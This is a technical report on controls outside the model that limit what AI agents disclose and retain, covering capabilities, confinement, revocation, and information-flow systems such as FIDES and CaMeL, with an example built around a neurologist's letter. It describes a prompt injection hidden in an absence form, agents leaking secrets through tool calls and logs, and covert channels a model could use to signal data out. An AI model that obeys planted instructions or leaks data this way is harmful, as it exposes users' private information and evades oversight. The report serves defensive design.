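# Limiting What AI Agents Disclose and Retain with Controls Outside the Model

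## What an agent keeps during a session, and where outside software can intervene

An AI agent consists of a language model and a program that runs the model in a loop and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. People use agents to read email, fill in forms, edit files and write to others. Much of that work involves documents that the agent is allowed to read but should not pass on. An agent that has read a confidential letter can repeat it, reword it, act on it, or save a note about it that remains after the user loses permission to read the letter.

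Developers can train a model to be discreet, and they can also put controls in the ordinary software around it. These controls borrow from operating-system security, where researchers have worked since the 1970s on letting a program use data without letting it pass the data on. The two most important ideas here are capabilities and labels. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and grants specified rights to it. A label is a tag on data that specifies who may read the data or how far to trust it, and anything derived from the data inherits the tag.

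Disclosure here means transferring information to any person, company, service or program, including the company that runs the model. Retention means keeping information, or anything derived from it, in a form someone can use later.

### The agent loop

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that call tools in a loop to finish a task the user gave in plain language. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) sets out the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the same steps apply to an assistant that handles letters and appointments. Suppose that on Monday a user asks such an assistant to book the appointment requested in a neurologist's letter. The letter contains a diagnosis of epilepsy, a request to book a brain scan and advice not to drive.

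1. The surrounding program puts together a text for the model: standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. This text is the context.
2. The program sends the context to the model, which usually runs on the servers of another company, the provider. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a request that the program perform some action. Here it asks the program to open the letter.
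3. The program opens the file and appends the contents to the context.
4. The program sends the enlarged context to the model. The model asks for the clinic's booking form to go out with certain fields filled in. The program submits the form and appends the confirmation, a scan on Thursday of the following week.
5. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call, in this case one that gives the user the time of the scan.

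The model produces text and has no direct access to the file system or the network. The surrounding program determines what happens to that text, which makes outside control possible.

Nothing in these steps changes the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model turns input into output. The model can fill in the form in step 4 only because the program has sent it the letter. The program must send the letter again at every later step, or the model will have no trace of it. Bolin explains that Codex resends the whole history with each request, so each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same arrangement for the company's Claude models. It adds that a developer may put replies into the history that Claude never wrote, and the model has no memory of the conversation to check them against.

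A program can therefore leave the letter out of the next call, and the model then works as if nobody had opened it, whereas an employer cannot make a human secretary forget a letter. Commercial software already does this, mostly to save money and keep the model focused on recent material. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that deletes the oldest tool results once the context passes a threshold, by default 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). The feature keeps the three most recent tool uses and replaces each deleted result with a placeholder.

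Some providers can store the conversation on their own servers, so that the program sends only what is new. Leaving something out then depends on the provider's controls as well. A provider may also train on conversations later, which would carry information into the weights of a future model, but not during the session. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on, but by default it does not train on business workspaces.

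### Where the copies are

Deleting the letter from the context removes one copy. By the end of Monday there may be several more.

| Place | What the letter may have left there | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | The full text, the tool calls, the model's replies | Surrounding program |
| Summary of a long session | Diagnosis, date of scan, advice on driving | Surrounding program |
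| Plan or task list | "Arrange lifts to work" | Surrounding program |
| Files and calendar | "Neurology, Thursday, 10:00" | User, or a program with write access |
| Memory store, kept for later sessions | "User cannot drive at present" | User or developer |
| Messages to other agents and services | The reason for the visit, on the booking form | Recipient |
| Provider's logs and caches | Prompts and replies that contain the letter | Provider |

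Summaries may retain sensitive information. When a history grows too long for the model, many programs have a model summarise it and continue from the summary. Under the default instruction Anthropic publishes for one such feature, the model should include the user's preferences and any promises made, and err on the side of including whatever would prevent duplicate work. This is sensible for a programming task, but when the task involves a medical letter, it favours keeping the diagnosis in the summary.

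In the current version of Codex, Bolin writes, the provider's server compresses the history and returns a list that includes an encrypted item, which preserves the model's "latent understanding of the original conversation". The surrounding program sends this item back with later requests but cannot read it, so it cannot check whether the item contains the letter or remove only that part. It can delete the whole item, but the agent would then lose track of its work.

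Clearing material from the context can create a copy elsewhere. Anthropic explains that if the developer combines context editing with a memory store, Claude receives a warning as the context nears the clearing threshold, so that it can first save important material to its memory files. A note about the letter may therefore stay in storage after the letter is cleared. The surrounding program also keeps the unedited history. By default, the arguments of old tool calls stay visible to the model, so if it typed the diagnosis into the booking form, the diagnosis remains in the context after the letter is gone.

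Messages to tools and other agents are easy to overlook because the user rarely sees them. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for privacy leaks in systems of several agents, tested two such channels with 100 scenarios per model. The agents forwarded unfiltered sensitive data to external tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model. Secrets appeared in the logs of the agents' internal reasoning in more than 60% of scenarios for all five models. The replies to the user contained almost no sensitive data, so someone who audited only those replies would miss both kinds of leak. The harm from a log entry depends on who can read the log, so the two figures should not count equally.

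*Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) argues on similar grounds that evaluators should look at everything an observer might see that depends on private data, including retrieved passages, tool-call arguments and text that tools echo back. In its experiments, memory was close to a worst case for leakage. Leaks through other channels were frequent but partial, and varied by channel and provider.

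The user has the least control over the provider's copies. OpenAI states in its developer documentation that it keeps abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days by default, and that the interface Codex uses stores responses for at least 30 days unless the developer turns storage off. OpenAI may also hold encrypted intermediate results of the model's computation for up to 24 hours, to avoid repeating work on the same text. Approved customers can have their content excluded from the logs, with some exceptions. Data sent to a third party's tool server falls under that party's retention rules. As this report uses the term, the first disclosure of the letter was therefore on Monday at step 4, when the program sent the text to the provider, before the assistant had written to anybody.

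### Wednesday and Friday

On Wednesday the user withdraws the assistant's access to the letter, and the file service will block any later attempt by the assistant to open it. On Friday the user asks the assistant to tell their employer that they will be absent the following Thursday.

The assistant could quote the letter from the conversation history, including the diagnosis. It could paraphrase the letter and write that the user is having tests after a seizure. Or it could write that the user will be away on Thursday and should not have any driving shifts for the time being. The last message doesn't mention an illness and has few words in common with the letter, but a manager could probably infer what kind of condition the user has.

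In each of these cases, the assistant works on Friday from the history, the summary or the memory note instead of opening the letter, so the file service receives no request to refuse. The permission check has worked as designed. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines a permission as a policy unit that represents one allowed operation or access. It stresses that permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next, so access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. According to the paper, revoking a permission can block future reads, but information that the workflow has already stored needs separate controls on its use and release, and nothing can recall information that has reached a recipient.

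Current products behave this way. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* warns that disconnecting an app does not automatically delete existing chats, saved files, the memory summary or other saved memories. Deleting a chat does not delete the saved memories that came from it, because OpenAI stores them separately. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a fact but leaves its source in place. To remove the fact, a user has to go through the summary, the saved memories, the regular and archived chats, the files and the connected apps.

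Research has given little attention to withdrawing an agent's permissions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that only 72 of its 435 works dealt with authority, meaning what an agent is allowed to do. Many mechanisms in that literature grant and check permissions, but almost none revoke them dynamically, let them expire, or audit whether the authority behind an action was still current when the agent acted.

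*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test for this problem, using a project collaborator instead of a patient. The tester runs three continuations of one history. The collaborator keeps access in the first, loses it in the second, and loses and then regains it in the third. In the letter example, the test would compare Friday's email with and without Wednesday's withdrawal. If the diagnosis appears equally often in both cases, the withdrawal has changed nothing that matters to the user.

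### Four points of control

Outside software can intervene before the model reads information, while that information is in the context, when the model requests a tool call, and while the information is in storage.

Control before reading gives the firmest result, because a model cannot repeat text that it never received. A file permission is the simplest case. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, extends the idea to an agent's memories. Each item carries an audience, the set of people who may see it, which the program records when it saves the item. Before every model call, the program looks up who is present in the conversation and admits an item only if

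V(C) ⊆ A for at least one authorised audience A of the item,

where V(C) is the set of people who can see the current conversation. If the program cannot establish who is present, it admits only public items. The item must also be current, which means that neither it nor anything it derives from has been superseded or revoked. That second condition would catch Monday's memory note on Friday, provided the program had recorded the letter as the note's source and treated Wednesday's withdrawal as a revocation.

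Liu tested the rule on 10,000 generated conversation histories. No forbidden item entered any of 200,000 contexts, whereas retrieval by relevance alone exposed forbidden items in 82% of its contexts. This result is not very surprising, because the rule excludes such items by construction. It holds only if the program identifies people correctly, records sources completely and checks every path from memory to the model. The rule also doesn't control what the assistant sends once an item is in the context. If the user had never withdrawn access and had asked for the email in a private chat, the diagnosis would have entered the context legitimately, because the only person present would have been the user, who may see everything. Whether the assistant may then send it to the employer is a question of authorising actions, which Liu places outside the scope of the design.

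Once the letter is in the context, outside software can do much less. It cannot control how the model interprets the text during a call, but it can drop the letter from the next call. It can also label the context so that later checks treat whatever the model writes from then on as possibly derived from the letter. Another option is to give the letter to a second model that has no tools and keep the text away from the model that plans the actions. As Liu points out, redacting a response does not undo the model's exposure to the information. If the provider counts as an outsider, the disclosure has already happened.

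The tool call is the last point before information goes to the employer, and the surrounding program can block the email there. It can reliably check the recipient and the type of action. It can also search the text for sentences from the letter, which would catch the quotation but not a paraphrase. The remark about driving shifts would get past almost any filter that examines only words.

Christodorescu and colleagues warn that enforcing a policy only at the final layer of tool calls can leave gaps. Bolin notes that in Codex, the sandbox that restricts file and network access applies only to the built-in shell tool, and tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. Restrictions can also be lost before a request reaches the service that carries it out. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows one summary to go to one person, but the mail service receives a credential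 that permits sending mail in general. The service validates the credential correctly and would deliver anything to anyone. Tools that seem only to fetch information can also disclose it. For example, a web search about epilepsy and driving reveals something to the search company about the person who asked.

Storage is the fourth point where outside software can intervene, and it offers strong control over memory files. Anthropic's memory feature works through tool calls, and the developer's application implements the file operations (*Memory tool*). The application can therefore refuse to save a note, label it, give it an expiry date or delete it when the user withdraws access to its source. ChatGPT already has a control of this kind, since OpenAI says that some sensitive sources and app calls can block new memories. Developers can control the provider's logs only through settings and contracts.

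### Why the model's own judgement is not enough

A capable model might well leave the diagnosis out of Friday's email without being told to. The clean replies in *AgentLeak* suggest that models are often careful in the text a user will see, though the same models put the same kind of data into tool calls. Christodorescu and colleagues object to relying on such care for security. If a model correctly refuses 99% of improper requests, an attacker can search for the 1% it accepts. Nobody can prove that the model will always follow a policy, and identical prompts can produce different outputs.

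Prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in content that the agent reads, makes this worse. The employer's absence form might contain a line in white text instructing assistants to state the medical reason and attach any supporting documents. The model receives that line in the same context as the user's request. Developers cannot fix this by having models ignore everything they read because, as Christodorescu and colleagues observe, agents need to take direction from what they find. For example, an agent learns how to use a tool from its documentation, and a bug report may refer to a second report that the agent should also read.

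Security engineers therefore assume that the model may try to send the quotation, the paraphrase and the inference, and ask whether the surrounding software can still stop all three. A crude rule could do so by blocking every message after Wednesday that could depend on the letter. But it would also block the one sentence the user wants the employer to have, about Thursday's appointment, because the assistant knows about the appointment only from the letter.

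## How operating systems confine programs, and what capabilities cannot limit

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes an early version of this problem, in which a customer runs somebody else's program, the service, on confidential data. The customer can already stop the service from opening any other files, but the service may still leak the input to the service's owner. A customer who gets a wrong answer can use it as evidence when claiming compensation, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign.

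A confined program can transmit information only to its caller. Lampson wanted to be able to confine any program, including a hostile one, and accepted that some programs would stop working as a result.

### Lampson's leaks

Lampson numbered his examples of leaks from 0 to 6. The last column of the table adds a rough equivalent for the assistant that has read the neurologist's letter.

| No. | What the service does | Channel | Equivalent for the assistant |
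|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keeps the data in its own memory until its owner calls it | Storage | A memory note saved on Monday and used on Friday |
| 1 | Writes to a permanent file in its owner's directory | Storage | A summary saved in a folder that colleagues can open |
| 2 | Writes to a temporary file that its owner can read before it disappears | Storage | An upload to a conversion service that deletes files after an hour |
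| 3 | Sends a message to a program its owner controls | Storage | A tool call to another company's server |
| 4 | Encodes the data in its bill | Legitimate | The wording of an email the user asked for |
| 5 | Opens and closes a file that its owner's program also tries to open | Storage | Opening a shared document so that others see it is in use |
| 6 | Varies how heavily it uses the machine | Covert | The number or timing of harmless web requests |

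A storage channel is anything the operating system maintains that a confined service can write and an unconfined program can read. A legitimate channel carries output the service has to send anyway. A covert channel is something not meant to carry information.

Leak 5 requires only that the service have permission to read files that its owner can write. Some systems prevent a program from opening a file that another program has open. The service can open a file to signal a 1 and close it to signal a 0, and the accomplice learns the bit by trying to open the same file. Two more files serve as clocks, so that each program knows when the other is ready for the next bit.

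Lampson's first requirement, an early limit on retention, is that a confined program be memoryless, meaning that it cannot preserve information within itself from one call to the next. Lampson thought this quite easy to enforce on most systems of the time. A single model call meets the requirement in that it leaves the weights unchanged, but the surrounding program reintroduces memory by resending the history and saving notes. Christodorescu and colleagues consider resetting an agent's context when the user sets a new task. They judge this secure, with the drawback that the agent loses what it had learned. After a reset on Friday, the assistant would not know about Thursday's scan if it had no notes and no access to the calendar.

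The simplest rule for stopping the remaining leaks is total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program. Lampson called this impractical, since even ordinary reading and writing involves the operating system. His more useful rule lets a confined program call another program if the customer trusts that program or the system confines it too. The employer's mail system meets neither condition. The service in Lampson's paper has to answer only its caller, but people use an assistant because it writes to others.

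The bill is the closest match to Friday's email, because both have to reach somebody outside. Lampson noted that suitably restricting the bill's form could reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. An absence notice with fixed wording and a single field for one of the next 30 days could carry at most log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. The quotation, the paraphrase and the remark about driving shifts would not fit in it, because they all need free text.

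To close the channel completely, Lampson required the caller to determine everything that goes into it, which he called masking. He noted that purchase orders work this way, although letting a customer set the bill seems absurd at first. The vendor publishes its terms, the customer computes the amount, and the vendor may reject the order. In the email example, the user would write the sentence and the assistant would only deliver it, which works but leaves the user to do most of the job.

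### Capabilities and revocation

Lampson assumed that the customer could keep the service away from other files. Capabilities, which Dennis and Van Horn described in 1966, are one way to do this. Miller and Shapiro work within that early model in *Paradigm Regained*. They describe a capability as a single reference that designates an object, carries permission to use it and provides the means of using it. A program can get a capability only by starting with it, receiving it in a message, or creating the object itself.

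Most operating systems instead store with each file a list of the users who may open it, and every program a user runs gets all of that user's access. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. With `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, `cp` receives two file names, so it must be able to open any file the user might have named. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens the two files and passes them to `cat`, which needs no other access.

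Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, illustrate the danger of the first arrangement with a compiler that has permission to write to a billing file called BILL. A user asks it to save debugging output to a file named BILL. The compiler overwrites the bills, using its own legitimate permission for an unintended purpose. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy. If the user had to supply a capability for the output file instead of a name, this attack would fail, because the user has no capability for BILL. An agent with a general credential for sending mail is in much the same position as the compiler.

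Programs can pass capabilities on, but only along existing connections. To give the assistant access to the letter, the user's file manager needs one capability for the letter and another for the assistant. If no chain of capabilities connects two groups of programs, no sequence of messages can create one.

Some researchers believed that capability systems could not revoke access, because nobody else can remove a capability from a program that holds it. Redell had already described a solution in 1974.

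1. On Monday the file manager creates a forwarder, which passes every request on to the letter, and a switch that turns the forwarder off.
2. It gives the assistant a capability for the forwarder and keeps the switch.
3. The assistant reads the letter through the forwarder. If it shares its access with a second program, that program also receives only the forwarder.
4. On Wednesday the file manager uses the switch. The forwarder drops its reference to the letter, and neither program can open the letter any more.

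This is better than what many current products offer, because it also cuts off everyone the assistant passed its access to. But it does not affect text the assistant has already read. Miller and Shapiro treat data as a special kind of object to which access is "knowledge limited rather than permission limited". A program has access to any number it already holds or can compute. By Wednesday the diagnosis is in the conversation history, so the assistant can use it without a capability for the letter.

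A list of permissions can also mislead about who can learn something. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, which is direct access, from authority, which includes whatever a program can do through others. If the assistant forwards each letter it reads to a scheduling agent, the scheduling agent has authority to read the letters even though it isn't on any list.

Miller and Shapiro mention forwarders that let only certain messages through. A forwarder for the letter could give the assistant the appointment details but refuse to give it the full text, so the assistant would have less to remember after Wednesday. But somebody has to decide in advance which questions are safe, and an assistant is useful partly because it can handle letters nobody has sorted into fields.

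### The dispute over the *-property

A separate line of work, which goes back to Bell and LaPadula in the 1970s, ranks information by secrecy. Each program has a clearance and each file a classification, and two rules apply:

- Simple security property: a program may read a file only if classification ≤ clearance.
- *-property (pronounced "star property"): a program may write to a file only if classification ≥ clearance.

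The first rule stops a program with low clearance from reading secrets. The second prevents a program that may read secrets from copying them to a less secret place. It has to block all writing to such places because the system cannot identify which bytes came from a secret. Under these rules, an assistant with clearance for medical letters could not write to an employer at all.

In 1984 Boebert argued that an "unmodified" capability machine, one in which capabilities are the only control on access to stored data, cannot enforce the *-property. Miller and colleagues retell his example. There are two memory segments, Low and High, and a program at each level. A trusted component hands out capabilities according to the two rules. The low program may read and write Low and may write to High. The high program may read and write High and may read Low. The attack has three steps:

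1. The low program writes its capability for writing to Low into the Low segment, as if it were ordinary data.
2. The high program, which may read Low, reads the capability and now holds it.
3. The high program reads a secret from High and writes it to Low, where the low program can read it.

The trusted component never broke the rules, and yet the secret has moved down.

Miller and colleagues agree that Boebert's conclusion holds for the machine he described, but reply that his argument depends on programs being able to send capabilities wherever they can send data. In nearly all capability systems, they write, the operating system or language runtime keeps capabilities separate from data. The trusted component can then issue separate rights for reading data, writing data, reading capabilities and writing capabilities, and withhold the two capability rights across levels. The low program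 can still store its capability in Low, but the high program can read only data from that segment, so step 2 fails.

Miller and Shapiro show a second way to block the attack, using a small program called a data diode. One side accepts an integer and the other side returns it. The low program holds only the writing side and the high program only the reading side, so integers can travel up, nothing can travel down, and capabilities cannot pass in either direction. They quote Boebert as later calling his own paper "no more than an offhand remark".

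According to lecture slides from Purdue University, the reply answers the claim that capability systems cannot confine programs, but does not fully answer the claim that they cannot limit how authority spreads. Jerry Leichter, in a mailing-list message quoted by Frantz (2015), admired the paper but complained that it "cheats a bit" by answering objections with extensions to the capability model. Both criticisms have some force, since the defence works only if somebody has controlled the connections between programs from the start. In practice, though, Miller and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument. They cite a formal proof that any capability system with independent controls on data and on capabilities can enforce both confinement and the *-property.

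Boebert's attack still works where a capability is just a string of characters, and agents often encounter such strings. Many document services issue links that open a file for anyone who has the link. If the neurologist's letter contains such a link to the scan results, an agent that reads the letter also gains access to the results, and anyone it emails the link to gains access too. Separating data from capabilities is difficult when both arrive as text in the same context.

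### Checking what a program starts with

KeyKOS and EROS, two operating systems built on capabilities, confined programs in practice. Miller and Shapiro explain the principle with a pocket calculator. A buyer who distrusts the manufacturer can still type in private figures, because the calculator has no wires to carry them back. In a capability system, capabilities serve as the wires.

KeyKOS used a mechanism called a factory to create new running copies of a program. In Miller and Shapiro's simplified version, the manufacturer puts the program's code into a factory and gives the factory to the customer. The customer checks that the factory came from a factory maker both sides trust. Such a factory contains code and no capabilities. The customer then starts a copy of the program and supplies every capability it begins with. If the customer supplies only an input file and an output file, the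 program can reach nothing else, whatever its code does. Two copies cannot communicate unless the customer connects them.

The method doesn't require anyone to read or understand the code, which makes it attractive for language models, whose behaviour nobody can fully predict from their weights. A user could have a downloaded model summarise the letter on a computer without a network connection, and the model would have no overt way to send the contents to anyone else. The same applies to a program that converts the letter to another file format.

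But the check works only for a program that the customer starts. Miller and Shapiro also consider a manufacturer who offers the calculator on a website. The customer cannot tell what that calculator is already connected to, and Miller and Shapiro do not claim to confine information given to it. Most agents have the same problem because they use a model on a provider's servers. Even with a local model, the user eventually has to supply a capability for sending email, and information can then leave in Friday's message.

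Covert channels also remain. Miller and Shapiro explicitly exclude them, because a model of permissions and messages describes only the effects that a system's rules define. Lampson had treated them as part of the confinement problem. In the sixth leak he lists, the service varies how much it computes relative to how much it reads and writes, and another program observes the effect on the machine's speed. The signal is noisy, but information theory provides encodings that carry a message reliably as long as the effect is not zero.

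Lampson proposed that the operating system hold the program to a pattern of activity specified by the caller, for instance by slowing it down or generating unnecessary disk accesses. Because this may take substantial resources, he suggested limiting the channel's capacity instead for customers who can tolerate some leakage. He also doubted that anybody could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

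A covert channel can leak sensitive information even when its capacity is low. Suppose an agent could signal one bit a minute by choosing whether to repeat a harmless web request. In a day it could transmit 1,440 bits, or 180 characters at eight bits each, and the word "epilepsy" would take 64 minutes. The leak would require a cooperating model and somebody who knows the code and watches the requests. For the user with the neurologist's letter, an indiscreet sentence in the email is a far more likely problem. An organisation that suspects an attacker has influenced its agent would have to take covert channels more seriously.

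### AC4A and the medical letter

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) presents a permission system for agents that draws on the Unix file system. A permission consists of a resource and an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. Resources form hierarchies, so permission for a year covers its months and days.

When an agent makes a call, AC4A intercepts it and runs a function supplied by the application to determine which permissions the call needs. From these, it subtracts whatever the user's granted permissions cover. The call proceeds only if nothing remains for any of the actions involved. In a browser, AC4A instead hides the parts of a page that the agent has no permission to see or use.

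AC4A treats the agent and its model as untrusted, so a model that misunderstands a request or follows a hidden instruction cannot exceed the permissions. It trusts applications to describe their own calls correctly. If a calendar reports that a call reads January when it reads until the middle of February, AC4A lets the agent see the extra weeks. Parts of a web page that nobody has mapped to a resource stay visible by default.

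Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A on a game of tic-tac-toe and on a flight booking that involves Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read the June calendar could not read July or create an event. These demonstrations do not show how often agents finish ordinary tasks under such restrictions, or how often users grant more permission than they should.

On Monday, the user would grant permission to read the letter and to submit the clinic's form. On Wednesday, the user would use AC4A's dashboard to remove the permission to read the letter, and AC4A would block every later attempt to open it. But if the user had also granted access to the whole medical folder, that permission would still cover the letter. Sharma and Grossman warn about such overlaps and leave the user to manage them.

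Sending Friday's email requires permission to message the employer, which the user has good reason to grant. AC4A would then let the email through whether it contained the quotation, the paraphrase or the remark about driving shifts. Sharma and Grossman state that AC4A controls access to resources and does not track how data moves through an agent. The application's function receives the arguments of each call, so a developer could add a word filter there, but the filter would have no record of where the words came from.

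AC4A is more helpful before the assistant reads anything. An application could treat the appointment request and the diagnosis as separate resources, and the user could grant access only to the request. If the clinic's form asks for the reason for the scan, the user would have to fill in that field or grant more access. The assistant could also still make inferences, since an appointment in a neurology department suggests a neurological complaint. Sharma and Grossman give a milder example: an agent allowed to see only this week's calendar finds an event marked "weekly" and so learns something about next week.

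Permissions in AC4A last until somebody removes them, and the agent does not have to specify which one it is using. If a user lets the agent edit a day's calendar to move one meeting, the agent can later delete another meeting on that day. Sharma and Grossman suggest permissions that expire after one use but have not settled who would decide on the expiry. AC4A also has a mode called YOLO, in which a language model grants whatever permissions the agent lacks. Sharma and Grossman say this mode offers no security beyond a log.

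### Two meanings of "capability"

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes another agent system, which issues single-use permissions and calls them "capabilities" in roughly the original sense of the word. Each side-effecting call gets its own capability, which specifies the operation, a budget and an expiry, among other things. The surrounding program uses up the capability before it carries out the call, so the agent cannot reuse it or transfer it to a different action. Of 400 test episodes with a coding agent, 231 ended in a safely completed task, and Santos-Grueiro observed no action that went ahead without the required authority.

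This system would prevent a hidden instruction in the employer's absence form from triggering a second email or changing the recipient. However, it is designed to keep untrusted text from directing actions and does not check whether the employer is allowed to read the email's contents.

CaMeL, an agent system that Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, uses "capability" in a different sense. As *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes it, one model turns the user's request into a program without seeing any tool results, and a quarantined model processes the untrusted content. Each data value carries a "capability" that records where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool's own policies check this record before a call goes ahead.

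In the older vocabulary, CaMeL's capabilities are a form of label. A token of authority determines whether a program may open the letter or send an email, while a label stays with the data after the program has opened the letter, so a policy can still check it on Friday. If the diagnosis is labelled so that only the user and the clinic may receive it, the email tool's policy can block a message containing it, even though the user has authorised the assistant to write to the employer.

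Girrens and Wang point out that this protection depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for every tool. If the developer wrote a careful policy for email but overlooked calendar event titles, the assistant could still put "Neurology, Thursday, 10:00" in a calendar that the employer can see.

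## FIDES: labelling everything the model has read

FIDES, an agent system from Microsoft, labels each piece of data an agent reads and also labels the model's context as a whole. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) call it deterministic because ordinary code, rather than the model, decides by fixed rules whether a tool call may go ahead.

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its context a language model used for a given reply, so FIDES treats every reply as derived from the whole context. If the context contains the neurologist's letter, everything the model writes from then on has the letter's restrictions, even text unrelated to the letter. This is a form of information-flow control, a general method in which a system tracks labels as programs process data and blocks outputs that the labels forbid.

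### Combining labels

A confidentiality label in FIDES can be a set of people who may read the data. When an agent combines two sources, only people who may read both may read the result. Suppose A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

The symbol ⊔, called a join, stands for combining two labels. The combined label excludes A because a summary of both documents could reveal something from the one A may not read. It excludes D for the same reason.

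These labels form a lattice, so they have an order, and any two of them have a least restrictive label that respects both. Data with the reader set S may move to a place with the reader set R only if R ⊆ S, so a move can remove readers but never add them. The simplest lattice of this kind has two levels, public and secret, as in a minimal version of Bell and LaPadula's rules.

A second label records whether data is trusted. An email from a stranger is untrusted because it may contain a prompt injection, and anything derived even partly from untrusted data is untrusted too. The neurologist's letter might carry the pair ({user, clinic}, trusted).

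Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a 2026 post about bringing these ideas into products, gives an office example. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't yet allowed to see them. Once the agent has read both emails, whatever it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't send Marco a reply without asking. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply.

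This example involves no attacker, only an agent that might have been careless. The rule is blunt enough that it would also stop the agent from replying to Priya on its own, because the agent has read Marco's email and she has not.

### Checking each tool call

In its basic form, the loop works as follows.

1. A tool returns data with labels. For an email, the tool can infer the readers from the addresses of the sender and recipients.
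2. The surrounding program adds the data to the context and joins its label to the label of the context.
3. The model replies. Its reply, including any tool call and the arguments of that call, inherits the label of the whole context.
4. Before it carries out a call, the program compares the labels with the policy for that tool. If the call violates the policy, the program blocks it or asks the user.
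5. If the call goes ahead, its result inherits the labels of the call, the arguments and any stored data the tool may have read. So does anything the tool writes to storage.

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The first allows an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if the call and its arguments are trusted. The second protects confidentiality by allowing a tool to send data only if every recipient belongs to the data's reader set.

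If the letter has the reader set {user, clinic}, the confidentiality policy blocks all three versions of Friday's email: the quotation, the paraphrase and the remark about driving shifts. The check doesn't depend on the wording, so it also blocks the one sentence the user wants to send.

Step 5 extends the protection to stored copies. Monday's memory note would still have the label {user, clinic} on Friday if the memory store keeps labels. But the published algorithms don't change the labels on existing copies when a user withdraws a permission. The label also specifies people, and it still includes the user, for whom the assistant works.

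Labels can be wrong from the start. Costa and colleagues note that people may have shared an email beyond its listed recipients. FIDES also labels the user's own instructions as public by default, so it doesn't protect the diagnosis if the user types it into a request, unless the developer sets a different label.

A developer can require a tool call to satisfy both policies or accept one that satisfies either. If either is enough, an email may go to someone outside the reader set as long as no untrusted text could have influenced the decision to send it, on the assumption that the user must then have intended the disclosure. Researchers call this robust declassification, and Microsoft's sample policy for Teams messages works this way.

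The either-or policy defends well against attackers but poorly against a model that shares more than the task requires. For example, if the letter is trusted and the user asks the assistant to tell the employer about Thursday, the assistant could attach the whole letter. The policy would allow this because the request came from the user.

### Hiding values from the planning model

In the basic loop, reading one confidential document restricts everything the agent does afterwards. Researchers call this accumulation of restrictions label creep. FIDES delays it by keeping restricted values out of the planning model's context.

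When a tool returns data, the program compares each field's label with the context's label. If adding a field would make the context more restricted, the program stores the value in its own memory and gives the model only a name for it, such as `#letter`. The model can use that name as an argument in a tool call, and the program substitutes the value and its label just before the call runs. The model can therefore request that `#letter` be sent to the clinic without receiving the text.

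This adapts an idea that the programmer Simon Willison published in 2023 and that CaMeL also uses. FIDES hides only the fields that would change the context's label, so the planner may still see an email's date, for example.

How much an agent can do with hidden values depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if a single sequence of tool calls and a single final response would be correct whatever the data contained. Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is such a task, since the planner only has to pass along a variable name. If the user wants a summary, some model has to read the emails, but the planner's next steps are the same whatever the emails contain. Creating a calendar event only if one of the emails asks for a meeting is data dependent, because the planner needs information from the emails before it can choose an action.

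For summaries and questions, the planner can call a quarantined model, which has no tools. The planner supplies the question, the names of the hidden values and the required type of answer. The answer goes into a new hidden value, which carries the labels of everything used to produce it. If the planner's next step depends on the answer, the planner can have the program reveal it, and the context then takes on the answer's label.

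The types are ordered by how much information they can carry, from a yes/no answer to a choice from a fixed list to free text. A yes/no answer has little room for a hidden instruction or a copied paragraph. FIDES enforces the types with constrained decoding, in which the software running the model permits only output that fits the requested type. The type becomes part of the label, so a policy can accept a yes/no answer from a source but reject free text from it.

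In one published example, a user asks the agent to book a hotel in Paris if its rating is above 4. The reviews stay hidden. The quarantined model checks whether the rating is high enough, the planner reveals only the result, "true", and the agent makes the reservation.

Friday's message could work in a similar way if the employer had an absence form with a separate date field:

1. The assistant looks up the clinic's confirmation, which has the reader set {user, clinic}. The program hides the text as `#confirmation`.
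2. The planner asks the quarantined model which of the next 30 days the appointment falls on. The answer goes into `#day`, with the reader set {user, clinic} and the type "choice from a list".
3. The planner submits the form with `#day` in the date field.
4. The strict confidentiality policy would block the form. A policy that accepts a choice from 30 days would let it through.

This is close to Lampson's restricted bill, though somebody still has to write the policy that accepts the date. The separate field also matters, because if the planner put the date into an ordinary email, the program would join the date's label with that of the surrounding text, and the email would be labelled as free text for {user, clinic} only.

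### What FIDES guarantees

The strongest property researchers usually ask of information-flow control is noninterference, which dates from 1982. It requires that if two runs of an agent start with the same public data but different secrets, someone allowed to see only public data cannot tell the runs apart. This covers the text of messages, which messages the agent sends, and their order.

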